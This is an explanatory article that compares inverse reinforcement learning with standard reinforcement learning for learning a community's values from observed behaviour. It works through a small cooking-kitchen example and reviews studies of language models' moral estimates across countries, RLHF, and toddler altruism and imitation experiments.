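# Learning culture-specific values from observed behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning compared with standard reinforcement learning

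## Rewards, observed behaviour and cultural values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people may have been trying to achieve from records of what they did. It reverses the more common reinforcement learning (RL), in which a designer defines success beforehand and a program learns by trial and error to achieve as much of it as possible. Researchers developed IRL to teach machines skills by demonstration. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), including the computer scientist Rajesh Rao and the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, have since proposed in *Culturally-attuned AI* that an AI system could use IRL to learn a particular community's values by watching its members. They tried the idea out on people playing a cooking game.

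### A cook with an onion

A cook holding an onion, for example, can drop it into her own pot or give it to a second cook, who stands across the counter with nothing in his hands.

The cook is the agent, the person or computer program that makes the choices. The state is the part of the current situation that bears on her choice, such as what she is holding, how many onions are in her pot, and whether the other cook has an onion. Dropping the onion in the pot and handing it over are actions. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always cook", "give the onion away whenever the other cook has none" and "give away one onion in five" are all policies.

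A policy describes what the cook does but not why. In this framework, the reason is the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible over time. The timescale matters because a detour to the counter may not reduce the reward immediately but may mean one fewer soup a minute later.

Designers usually build the reward function out of features, which are measurable properties of a situation. With two features, the simplest version looks like this:

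reward = *w*₁ × (onions in her own pot) + *w*₂ × (onions in the other cook's hands)

If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0, the cook has no reason to give away an onion, but raising *w*₂ to 2 makes an onion worth more in the other cook's hands than in her own pot. Her generosity is therefore represented entirely by *w*₂. She can only care about things that someone has included as features, so no choice of these two weights can express a preference for helping a tired colleague over a lazy one.

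In RL the designer writes the reward function, and the algorithm searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. In IRL the designer supplies recorded behaviour, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain it. In the University of Washington's tennis example, an RL robot receives a reward when it scores points, while an IRL robot watches professionals play, infers goals such as scoring points, and learns to emulate the players by pursuing those goals.

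Both robots may end up playing decent tennis, but inferring the rewards from observed play seems needlessly indirect when the rulebook already defines the score. IRL is more appealing for learning values such as generosity, because no rulebook specifies how much reward a gift to a stranger should earn. The two methods can also work together. Once an agent has inferred a reward function through IRL, it can use ordinary RL to find the actions that earn the most reward under it.

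San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) criticises RL more strongly, arguing that it often assumes values are static and universal. This criticism is slightly overstated, because a designer could write one reward function for Lagos and another for Lima. But the designer would have to know what people in each city value and keep updating the functions as those values changed.

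### Values and norms

In the everyday sense, a value is something that a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. The technical literature also uses the word for the numbers that a reward function attaches to features. Much of the interest in this subject comes from the hope that these numbers can capture values in the everyday sense, so it helps to distinguish the two meanings.

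A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour. Descriptive norms concern what people do, and injunctive norms concern what they approve of. In a kitchen where most cooks give onions away, giving is a descriptive norm. If the cooks also think badly of anyone who never gives, it is an injunctive norm too. The two can differ, as when most people in an office leave dirty cups in the sink although everybody disapproves of it. To learn about the disapproval, an observer needs to see reactions, such as praise or complaints, as well as what people do with their cups.

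A learner of this kind therefore risks mistaking common behaviour for accepted behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could absorb prejudice and discrimination if these are prevalent in the group it observes, and they suggest filtering both the data it learns from and its resulting behaviour. But someone has to write the standard that a filter applies, which brings back some hand-written values.

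Oliveira and colleagues define culture as the "dynamic values, norms, and behaviors shared by a social group", which people continually take up and reshape. Their emphasis on change is well supported. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, review research that found individualism rising in nearly every society studied, though at very different speeds, and several Soviet successor states turning back towards traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. The values a machine learns from a community may therefore describe that community poorly a decade later.

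A cultural group is a set of people whom a researcher takes to share values, norms and practices. Surveys mostly define these groups by country, while the cooking-game experiment grouped US residents by whether they described themselves as White or Latino.

The value studied in that experiment is altruism, or more exactly altruistic behaviour, which means acting to benefit someone else at a loss to oneself. The definition does not specify a motive, so the cook who gives away an onion and therefore delivers less soup has behaved altruistically even if she hoped to get one back. Oliveira and colleagues chose altruism partly because earlier research had found that it differs between industrialised countries, between small-scale traditional societies, and between children from different cultural backgrounds.

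### Why one set of values may not do

In *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, the journalist Eric Dolan (2026) reports a study in which students from 41 cultural groups ranked how much different beings and things matter morally. The groups agreed on most of the order, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom. They disagreed in the middle, where only 21 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. A single ranking for the whole world would therefore be right about much of the order, but wrong for about half of these groups on a question relevant to immigration and conservation.

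The AI systems that most people now use are large language models, such as ChatGPT, which learn to write and answer questions from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the English-speaking internet. Aliah Zewail, a psychology graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and three colleagues tested how well these models estimate what people in different countries consider right and wrong. Their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in March 2026 (University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2026).

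For the human side of the comparison, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated moral statements on a scale from one to five. The statements measured six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. In an article for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the researchers give two of the purity statements, one about treating the human body as a temple and one about being bothered by careless swearing. In 2024 they gave the same statements to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked for the answers of an average citizen of each country.

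Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers asked each question ten times and then computed the Euclidean distance between the models' estimates and the survey for each country. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences on the six values, so it measures the size of the error but not its direction. It was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that care was the value the models most clearly overestimated and purity the one they underestimated.

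The models still underestimated non-Western populations when the researchers used local languages and compared the output with 4,666 new participants from nine countries, so the use of English does not fully explain the result. Dolan also reports the same pattern under a second theory of morality, with data from 63 countries. The main weakness in the human data is online recruitment, which probably brought in people who are better connected and better educated than their neighbours. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that does not correct this bias.

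A bigger reservation is that the models are old. The researchers say in La Nación that they do not know whether newer ones make the same errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the six-value test on current systems. Other teams have compared recent models with the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running questionnaire on religion, family, politics and work, and their findings are milder and more mixed.

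Daryani and colleagues compared the survey's results on ten indicators in 40 countries with the answers of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They placed both on the same two-dimensional map, with one axis running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The models generally put a country close to its position in the latest survey, but lagged several years behind. They reproduced only part of the change that the surveys record since about 1999, added movement where little had occurred, and rarely reflected a country's reversal of direction. Language models now seem able to place other societies, at least for national averages on ten questions, but they still have trouble tracking cultural change.

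How closely a model's answers match a country's values also depends on how the question is asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models and measured the gap between each answer and the actual spread of answers in a country, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.343 when no country was mentioned. Telling it where the user came from barely reduced the gap (0.336), but asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for a prediction reduced the gap only from 0.312 to 0.293. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the models gave one answer per question and no single answer can match a population whose answers vary. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that a model may be able to forecast what people in a country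 would say, yet make little use of that ability when a user from that country asks for its own answer.

Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară* reports that The Economist put WVS questions to 25 leading models without mentioning a country. Nearly all gave secular and socially liberal answers, some more so than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931, which gave much more conservative answers. This suggests that the choice of training text strongly shapes the values a model expresses.

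### Three claims

Oliveira and colleagues offer their approach as an answer to this "one-size-fits-all" AI. In the University of Washington release, Rao says that "we shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems". None of the surveys above shows that a system that learned from watching people would do better than one that learned from reading about them. The surveys also measure what people say they endorse, while IRL works from what people do. The proposal therefore needs its own evidence, and it rests on three claims.

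The first is that values can be inferred from behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues distinguish their method from projects that ask people for explicit moral judgements, such as the Moral Machine experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars, and from behavioural cloning, which copies people's actions without inferring their purpose. An agent that has learned a reward function can apply it in a situation where it has no example to copy. But the same action fits several rewards. Our cook may want the other cook to do well, or expect a return, or enjoy looking generous, and a reward function that reproduces her behaviour in this kitchen may not capture what she cares about. It would then probably fail to predict her behaviour elsewhere, which is why tests in new situations are so important.

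The second claim is that children learn values in a similar way. Meltzoff says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", meaning that parents act the way they want their children to act and the children absorb it. This comparison supports the case for IRL only by giving some reason to think that behaviour carries enough information for a learner to pick up values from it. IRL might work on a computer even if children learned values mainly from being told, and children who learn by watching may not infer anything like a reward function.

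The third claim is that the people observed can represent their community. Oliveira and colleagues do not list it among their hypotheses, but the practical use they have in mind depends on it. Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a specific culture's values before deploying it there. For that to work, the people in the recordings have to resemble the people who will live with the system, and the resemblance has to hold in the situations where the system will act. A group's average may also fail to describe any of its members. If half the cooks in a town give away every onion and the other half give away none, an agent that gives away every second onion matches the town's average but not the behaviour of any cook. San Diego State University reports that the researchers do not want their work to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. An agent that learned a group's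 average and applied it to each member would do that even if the recordings were good.

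## A small kitchen: a written reward and an inferred reward

An invented kitchen, small enough to solve by hand, illustrates the difference between the methods. A cook takes onions from a box one at a time. She either drops each onion into her own pot or shares it by leaving it on a bridge, a shelf from which the cook next door can pick it up. The bridge is three steps farther from the box than her pot is. Two groups of cooks have worked here. Of the 100 onions recorded for each group, Group A shared 20 and Group B shared 10.

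The RL agent will do without this record, while the IRL agent and the behavioural clone will both learn from it.

### A written reward

Suppose the designer gives the RL agent 10 points for every soup from its own pot and nothing for anything else. A soup takes two onions, so there are only two states when the agent picks up an onion, one with the pot empty and one with it half full. The agent has to look ahead a little, because an onion dropped into an empty pot earns nothing until another one follows.

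The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, takes care of the looking ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and a closely related branch of economics, write it much like this:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and "max" is the value of the best action in each. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In this kitchen, γ is 0.9, and the sum has only one term because the next state is always certain.

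If the agent always cooks, the value of a half-full pot is 10 points plus 0.9 times the value of an empty pot, and the value of an empty pot is 0.9 times that of a half-full one. Solving these two equations gives 52.6 for the half-full pot and 47.4 for the empty pot. Sharing uses up a turn and leaves the pot as it was, so its value is 0.9 times that of the current state.

| State of the pot | Q for cooking | Q for sharing |
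|---|---|---|
| Empty | 47.4 | 42.6 |
| Half full | 52.6 | 47.4 |

Cooking has the higher value in both states, so the agent never shares. Other numbers give the same result as long as the reward for soup is positive and γ is below 1, because sharing an onion only delays the next soup.

The designer could add a bonus for sharing. With a bonus of 4.7 points per onion, the agent still never shares. With 4.8, an agent that starts with an empty pot shares every onion and never cooks. Unless two actions tie exactly, no bonus will make the agent share one onion in five, because an agent that strictly maximises its reward has no reason to act differently in the same state. People often do, which matters when inferring a reward from their behaviour.

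The agent does not need to know the probabilities in the Bellman equation. It can learn the Q values by trial and error with Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each action the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of an action's value and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference is added to the old value. If all the Q values start at zero and α is 0.5, the first soup raises the value of cooking with a half-full pot from 0 to 5. The next onion that goes into an empty pot earns no points, but the value of that action rises to 2.25 because it leads to a half-full pot, where cooking is now valued at 5. Over many onions, these updates carry the value of the soup back to the actions that led to it.

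For Q-learning to reach the right values, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, including those that look worse. Designers often ensure this by having it take a random action a small fraction of the time. An agent in this kitchen will therefore leave a few onions on the bridge while it is learning, and an onlooker might mistake this for generosity. The agent stops leaving them once the designer turns off the random actions.

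### From behaviour back to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the problem by asking which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that could do a job well. One difficulty was that a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and many less trivial rewards also make it optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

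The assumption that people act optimally fails in the kitchen. For simplicity, from here on we treat each onion as a separate choice between the pot and the bridge, with no effect on later choices. A strict maximiser would then share every onion or none, unless sharing and cooking were worth exactly the same. Group A shared 20 onions in 100 and Group B shared 10, so the method infers that both groups value sharing and cooking equally. It assigns them the same reward and loses the difference between them.

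In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed for behaviour as good as the demonstrator's rather than recovery of the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the kitchen formula with *w*₁ and *w*₂. Under that assumption, two policies that produce the same features in the same amounts earn the same total, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore only has to match the demonstrator's average feature counts.

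Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy so far by the largest margin, then runs RL to find the best policy for those weights. It adds that policy to the collection and repeats these steps until the margin is nearly zero. At the end, a person can choose one of the policies, or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run.

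Strict maximisation produces only two policies, "share everything" and "share nothing", so a mixture that matches Group A's average must draw the first with a probability of 20% and the second with a probability of 80%. Over a run of five onions, the agent gives away either all five or none. Its average matches the group's, but its behaviour resembles that of hardly anyone in the group, unless Group A really does consist of people who share everything and people who share nothing.

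Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many different mixtures match the same feature counts, and that nothing in the earlier method says which to use. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. This distribution matches the observed counts and adds no further preferences of its own. It has a simple form:

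P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) / Z

A path is a whole course of action, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. For a run of five onions in Group A, the formula gives each onion an independent 20% chance of being shared. The cook shares one onion in 41% of runs, none in 33%, and all five in about one run in 3,000.

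Scoring whole paths also avoids a problem with scoring one decision at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, where the first junction separates one route from the other two. A rule that splits the probability evenly at every junction gives the single route 50% and the other two 25% each, although a driver has no reason to prefer the single route.

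They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The features were the miles a route covered on each type of road and the number of each kind of turn. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80% of the paths, which overstates the result, because the model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. The drivers' behaviour did reveal preferences beyond arriving quickly, though the fastest route already matched most of their driving.

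### Fitting the two groups

With only two options, the formula shrinks to one line. Let d be the reward for sharing minus the reward for cooking. Then:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The cook shares half her onions when d = 0 and fewer as d falls further below zero, but she never stops completely. The rule multiplies d by a rationality parameter, here set to 1, which controls how consistently she picks the option she values more.

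To fit d, the program looks for the value that makes the record as probable as possible. Differentiating the logarithm of that probability and dividing by the number of onions leaves a very simple gradient:

observed frequency of sharing − predicted frequency of sharing

If the model shares too much, the gradient is negative and d comes down. For Group A, starting from d = 0, the model predicts 0.5 and the record has 0.2, so the first gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Adding the whole gradient to d each time gives this sequence:

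| Updates made | d | Predicted sharing | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 10 | −1.21 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| At the end | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Group B starts with a gradient of −0.4 and ends at d = −2.20. A case this small doesn't need the loop, because d is the logarithm of the odds: ln(20/80) = −1.39 and ln(10/90) = −2.20. Both values are negative because both groups usually cook. Group B's is lower, so on this reading its cooks find sharing less worthwhile.

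A hundred onions is not much evidence. If the choices were independent, the 95% range around Group A's d would run from about −1.9 to −0.9, and the range around Group B's from about −2.9 to −1.5. These ranges overlap, so a cautious statistician would want more data before drawing any conclusions about the groups.

In a kitchen where each choice affects later ones, d becomes the difference between two Q values, which depend on everything the cook does afterwards. Each time the program changes the weights, it must recompute how a cook with those weights would behave. It does this by solving a softened Bellman equation, in which a smooth function of all the Q values replaces the maximum. It then computes how often each feature would occur under the resulting policy, compares this with the record, and adjusts the weights. Ziebart and colleagues could do this because they knew the road map. When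 the state is a screen full of moving cooks, researchers replace the table of weights with a neural network, as Oliveira and colleagues did for their cooking game.

Economists had been using the same formula for decades. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice in the 1970s, which Rust himself extended in 1987 to choices with later consequences. In the economists' models, the cook always does what is best for her, and her behaviour looks random only because the observer misses some of her reasons. For example, perhaps her neighbour has run out of onions, or her feet hurt. Much of the IRL literature instead attributes the randomness to the cook, who either prefers variety or tends to make mistakes. The fitted d is the same under both interpretations, but under the economists' one, Group A's 20 shared onions may all have been deliberate gifts, made when the occasion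 called for them.

### A clone, and a bridge that moves

Behavioural cloning fits the record with much less work. Group A's clone shares with a probability of 20% and Group B's with a probability of 10%. Both match the record exactly as well as the inferred rewards do, so IRL has no advantage as long as the kitchen stays the same.

Now someone refits the kitchen so that the bridge, which was three steps farther from the box than the pot, is three steps nearer. Suppose we know that each step reduces a cook's reward by 0.2 units. Group A's old d of −1.39 then consists of −0.6 for the three extra steps and −0.79 for everything else about giving an onion away. In the new kitchen, sharing takes three fewer steps, so the −0.6 becomes +0.6 and d rises by 1.2, to −0.19. Group B's d rises from −2.20 to −1.00. With these values, the choice rule gives 45% sharing for Group A and 27% for Group B.

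The clones stay at 20% and 10%. Their training data had the bridge in only one place, so they could not learn that its position matters.

The inferred rewards owe this advantage to the step cost, which did not come from the record. Nothing in the record can separate a dislike of walking from a dislike of giving, because every shared onion involved the same walk. With other step costs, the same 200 onions lead to quite different predictions:

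| Assumed cost of one step | Group A shares | Group B shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 55% |

If the step cost is zero, IRL makes the same predictions as the clone. The step cost also has to be on the same scale as the rewards, since doubling the rationality parameter changes these predictions exactly as much as doubling the step cost does. Someone could use the same information to correct the clone by hand, but the result would effectively be an IRL model. The reliable way to learn the step cost would be to watch the cooks with the bridge in more than one place.

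Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this point more generally in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. IRL can carry behaviour over to a changed environment only if the researcher assumes a model of behaviour, a rule that links what people want to what they do. Even then, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well may lead to different actions in the new environment.

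An inferred reward can also go wrong by absorbing facts about the place where the program learned it. Anyone who carried Group A's −1.39 into the new kitchen without splitting it would predict 20% sharing, just like the clone. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant with two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a second program cannot tell from the demonstrations, failed completely. The ant trained by adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the effects of the particular environment, developed a new crawling gait. The mathematical guarantee for that separation holds only when actions have fully predictable results and the reward depends only on the state.

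IRL can also need fewer demonstrations than copying does. Abbeel and Ng compared the two on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The copying program repeated the expert's action in any square the demonstrations covered and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL program came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations, because it had to learn only 64 weights and could then plan a route from anywhere. Here too, some of the advantage came from outside the demonstrations, since the program already had a model of how movement on the grid worked and could calculate the best policy exactly.

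### Where each method does better

RL is the obvious choice when the goal is easy to write down. In chess, a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and nobody disputes this. Rawat and Rust note that programs trained with this reward by playing against themselves became better than any human player. Demonstrations by grandmasters would have been a poor substitute for the rules, because training a program to reproduce grandmasters' play would not have encouraged it to play better than they did.

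A reward is hard to write when people can recognise a goal but not write it down. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write a reward function for driving well. Keeping a safe distance, maintaining a reasonable speed and not changing lanes too often all matter, but a reward function needs an exact weight for each. In practice, they say, engineers keep adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks right. The alternative is to infer the reward from behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers did this for Google Maps, inferring travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

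IRL is limited by the people it learns from. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions, and the learned weight on collisions was −0.08. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.23. The program reproduced the character of both styles. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, which for the nasty driver means hitting cars.

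RL and IRL also overlap. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm runs RL in every round to find out what behaviour its latest guess at the reward would lead to, and maximum-entropy IRL solves its softened Bellman equation at the same step. IRL therefore takes a lot of computation, because the program has to solve the whole decision problem repeatedly.

A designer who combines the two must also choose how the agent acts on the inferred reward. An ordinary RL agent that maximised either group's inferred reward would never share, whichever side the bridge was on, because d is negative for both groups. The cultural difference in the rewards would therefore not appear in its behaviour. To share like Group A, the agent has to keep choosing by the same partly random rule that the IRL program used to interpret the cooks. Whether it should do so is debatable. If the unshared onions were mistakes, a better agent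 would not repeat them, and if the cooks had reasons that the observer missed, an agent that shares at random one time in five would share as often as they did but without regard to those reasons.

### Learning a reward from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lies between the two. The agent learns by RL, as in the first kitchen, but instead of the designer writing the reward, a program fits one to people's stated preferences between examples of behaviour. Developers widely use RLHF to train language models after a first stage, closely resembling behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to predict human text.

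In a common version of RLHF, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The program fits rewards so that the probability of preferring the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is now the first answer's reward minus the second's. This is the same rule as in the kitchen example, applied to a rater's choice instead of a cook's.

Ratings and recorded behaviour can lead to opposite rewards. Suppose 100 people from Group A's town watch one clip of a cook sharing her onion and another of her keeping it, and 70 prefer the first. The fitted reward difference between sharing and keeping is ln(70/30), or +0.85, whereas the difference inferred from the behaviour of cooks in the same town was −1.39. An agent that maximised the first reward would share every onion, and one that maximised the second would share none. Ratings are closer to the injunctive norm, and recordings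 are closer to the descriptive norm. Approval may well be the better guide for teaching a machine a community's values. But raters can approve of sharing without giving anything up, and if a company hires them from another community, their ratings will reflect what that community approves of.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both RLHF and traditional IRL for learning the reward and the agent's policy together. They argue that the reward then depends on what that agent happened to try, and is hard to inspect, correct or reuse with another model. They consider direct preference optimisation a more extreme case of the problem, since it adjusts a language model directly from people's comparisons and never produces a separate reward.

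They propose learning a reward from recorded examples alone, with no agent involved. For a language model, this would mean breaking text into meaningful features and learning a score over them, which auditors could examine and repair piece by piece. The paper appeared in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas" and is best read as a design. A reward that people can inspect would help them see what a machine had concluded about their community. But the score in this design reflects how closely something resembles the expert examples, so it depends heavily on who counts as an expert. If the examples were simply everything that Group A's cooks did, keeping the onion would score highest, because they did that 80 times in 100.

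## Toddlers who gave away fruit: how children take up community norms

Oliveira and colleagues used no data from children; their agents learned from 300 adults playing an online game. The researchers mention children only as a precedent for learning values by watching. I-LABS, the University of Washington institute that Meltzoff co-directs, makes this comparison most boldly in *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, which describes learning from observed behaviour as "the same way that children learn".

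The child study closest to the AI one used fruit instead of onions. Two of its three authors, Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, also worked on the AI study.

### The dropped fruit

Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, tested 96 infants from the Seattle area, all about 19 months old. Each infant first played for a few minutes with a man they did not know. He then stood behind a table, held up a piece of fruit and named it. For half the infants, chosen at random, he fumbled the fruit so that it landed on a tray on the floor, on the infant's side of the table and out of his reach. He reached for it, looked at it for ten seconds, then looked back and forth between the fruit and the infant for ten more. He never asked for the fruit or thanked anyone, and he ended each turn by saying "Ah, interesting" whatever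 the infant had done. Each infant had four turns, with banana, blueberry, grape and strawberry.

In the control group, he tossed the fruit onto the same tray on purpose and rested his hands on the table. The fruit therefore started and finished in the same places for all the infants, and the groups differed only in whether he seemed to want it back.

In a second experiment, with new infants, the researchers asked parents to come just before their child's next meal or snack.

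| Experiment | Average time since eating | Gave fruit when the man reached | Gave fruit when he did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 hours | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Second | 2.2 hours | 9 of 24 (38%) | 0 of 24 |

The delay made the fruit more tempting. Infants in the second experiment licked, mouthed or swallowed it on 24% of turns, up from 9%. Fewer of them gave any away, but a drop from 14 infants to nine could easily be due to chance. Across both experiments, 23 of the 48 infants who saw the man reach gave him something, and ten of those 23 gave him all four pieces. Fourteen gave on the first turn, before they could have learned anything from his response.

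The contrast with the control group is large enough to take seriously, even in a small study. But an extra hour without food is a mild hardship, and the researchers had no measure of how hungry each infant was. They also excluded 36 other infants, half because of equipment problems and most of the rest because they were fussy or would not let go of a parent. Barragan and Meltzoff later wrote in *Social experience predicts infant altruism* that more than half of the infants helped, which is true of the first experiment but not of the two combined.

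Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, doubt that this was a test of sharing. By their definition, people share food only when they control it and could keep it. The infants could have kept the fruit, since the table blocked the man's way, but he had been holding it a moment earlier and plainly wanted it back. They therefore compare the test to the standard out-of-reach tasks, in which infants hand an adult an object the adult cannot reach.

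Barragan and colleagues point out that infants in the control group also saw the man start with the fruit, and almost none of them returned it. This is a weak defence, because the man in that group threw his fruit away and so had not lost it. In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Meltzoff himself compares the fruit to a dropped dollar bill, which a passer-by might return or run off with. Few people would call returning the bill a donation, even though it is a decent thing to do.

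Still, the objection is more about what to call the behaviour than about how toddlers generally behave. Kopp and colleagues describe a Canadian experiment in which each child received their own box of crackers. When an adult who had none asked for some without speaking, 40% of 18-month-olds and 58% of 24-month-olds shared.

A bigger difficulty for the comparison with AI is that no infant in the fruit experiment watched anybody give food away. The experiment recorded what infants do at 19 months, so it cannot show how they came to do it. Only the parents' reports about their families bear on learning.

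### Siblings and family background

Barragan and colleagues recorded whether each infant had siblings and how the parents identified the infant's ethnicity. They combined Asian infants and Hispanic or Latino infants into one category because social psychologists describe both backgrounds as relatively interdependent, meaning that families put more weight on a child's connection to other people. They then used regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed, to predict the percentage of turns on which an infant gave fruit.

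Having siblings was associated with a rate of giving 14 percentage points higher, and having an Asian or Latino background with a rate 31 points higher. These two factors explained 10% of the variation between infants, on top of the 19% explained by whether the man reached for the fruit. The 95% intervals are wide, from about 2 to 26 points for siblings and from about 11 to 51 for background.

Even those ranges probably make the result for background look stronger than it is. Parents described only four of the 96 infants as Asian and six as Hispanic or Latino (another 14 were multiracial). Only one infant in the control group gave any fruit, so nearly all of the difference must come from the infants among these ten who saw the man reach. If chance split the ten evenly between the two groups, there may have been about five.

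Barragan and colleagues urge caution because their sample was small, parents who bring a child to a laboratory are unusual, and they lacked data on families' economic circumstances. The University of Washington (2025), in its release about the AI study, leaves out these cautions and presents the cultural difference as an established finding. Oliveira and colleagues also cite the Barragan study when they write that altruism varies with children's cultural background.

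Other research makes such a difference plausible but does not establish its size or direction. Kopp and colleagues report that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru all help adults in the laboratory, at somewhat different rates. They also report that children from Indigenous and Indigenous-heritage communities in the Americas take more initiative with household chores than middle-class North American children do.

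### Goals behind movements

The evidence is better for another part of the comparison, that children look past a person's movements to what the person is trying to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 40 toddlers aged 18 months five objects made specially for the study, so that none of them could have seen the objects before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull. Ten toddlers watched an adult pull it apart. Ten others watched him try three times and fail because his hand kept slipping off the end. He showed no frustration.

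Most toddlers still pulled the object apart when their turn came. Across the five objects, toddlers completed the action in 80% of trials after seeing failed attempts and in 76% after seeing successful ones. Control groups completed it in 24% of trials after seeing no demonstration and in 20% after seeing the adult handle the objects in other ways. A behavioural clone trained on the failed attempts would have learned to copy the failures, such as letting its hand slip.

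A failed attempt might suggest the completed action even to a child who isn't thinking about what the adult intended. If an adult keeps dropping a loop next to a peg, for example, a curious child may try putting the loop on the peg. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely, at least for the dumbbell. Sixty new toddlers watched either a person or a pair of mechanical pincers pull at it and slip off. The movements were closely matched, but 60% of the toddlers who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of those who watched the machine.

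Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects. The distinction may be less sharp than that. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a 2024 review, includes studies in which infants as young as six and a half months identified the goals of human-like robots.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether infants also consider why someone chose a particular way of reaching a goal. They showed 14-month-olds a woman switching on a light box with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while using both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, nine of the 13 infants in the first group used their foreheads, compared with three of the 14 in the second. The proposed explanation, which psychologists call rational imitation, is that the infants thought the woman must have had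 a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were full.

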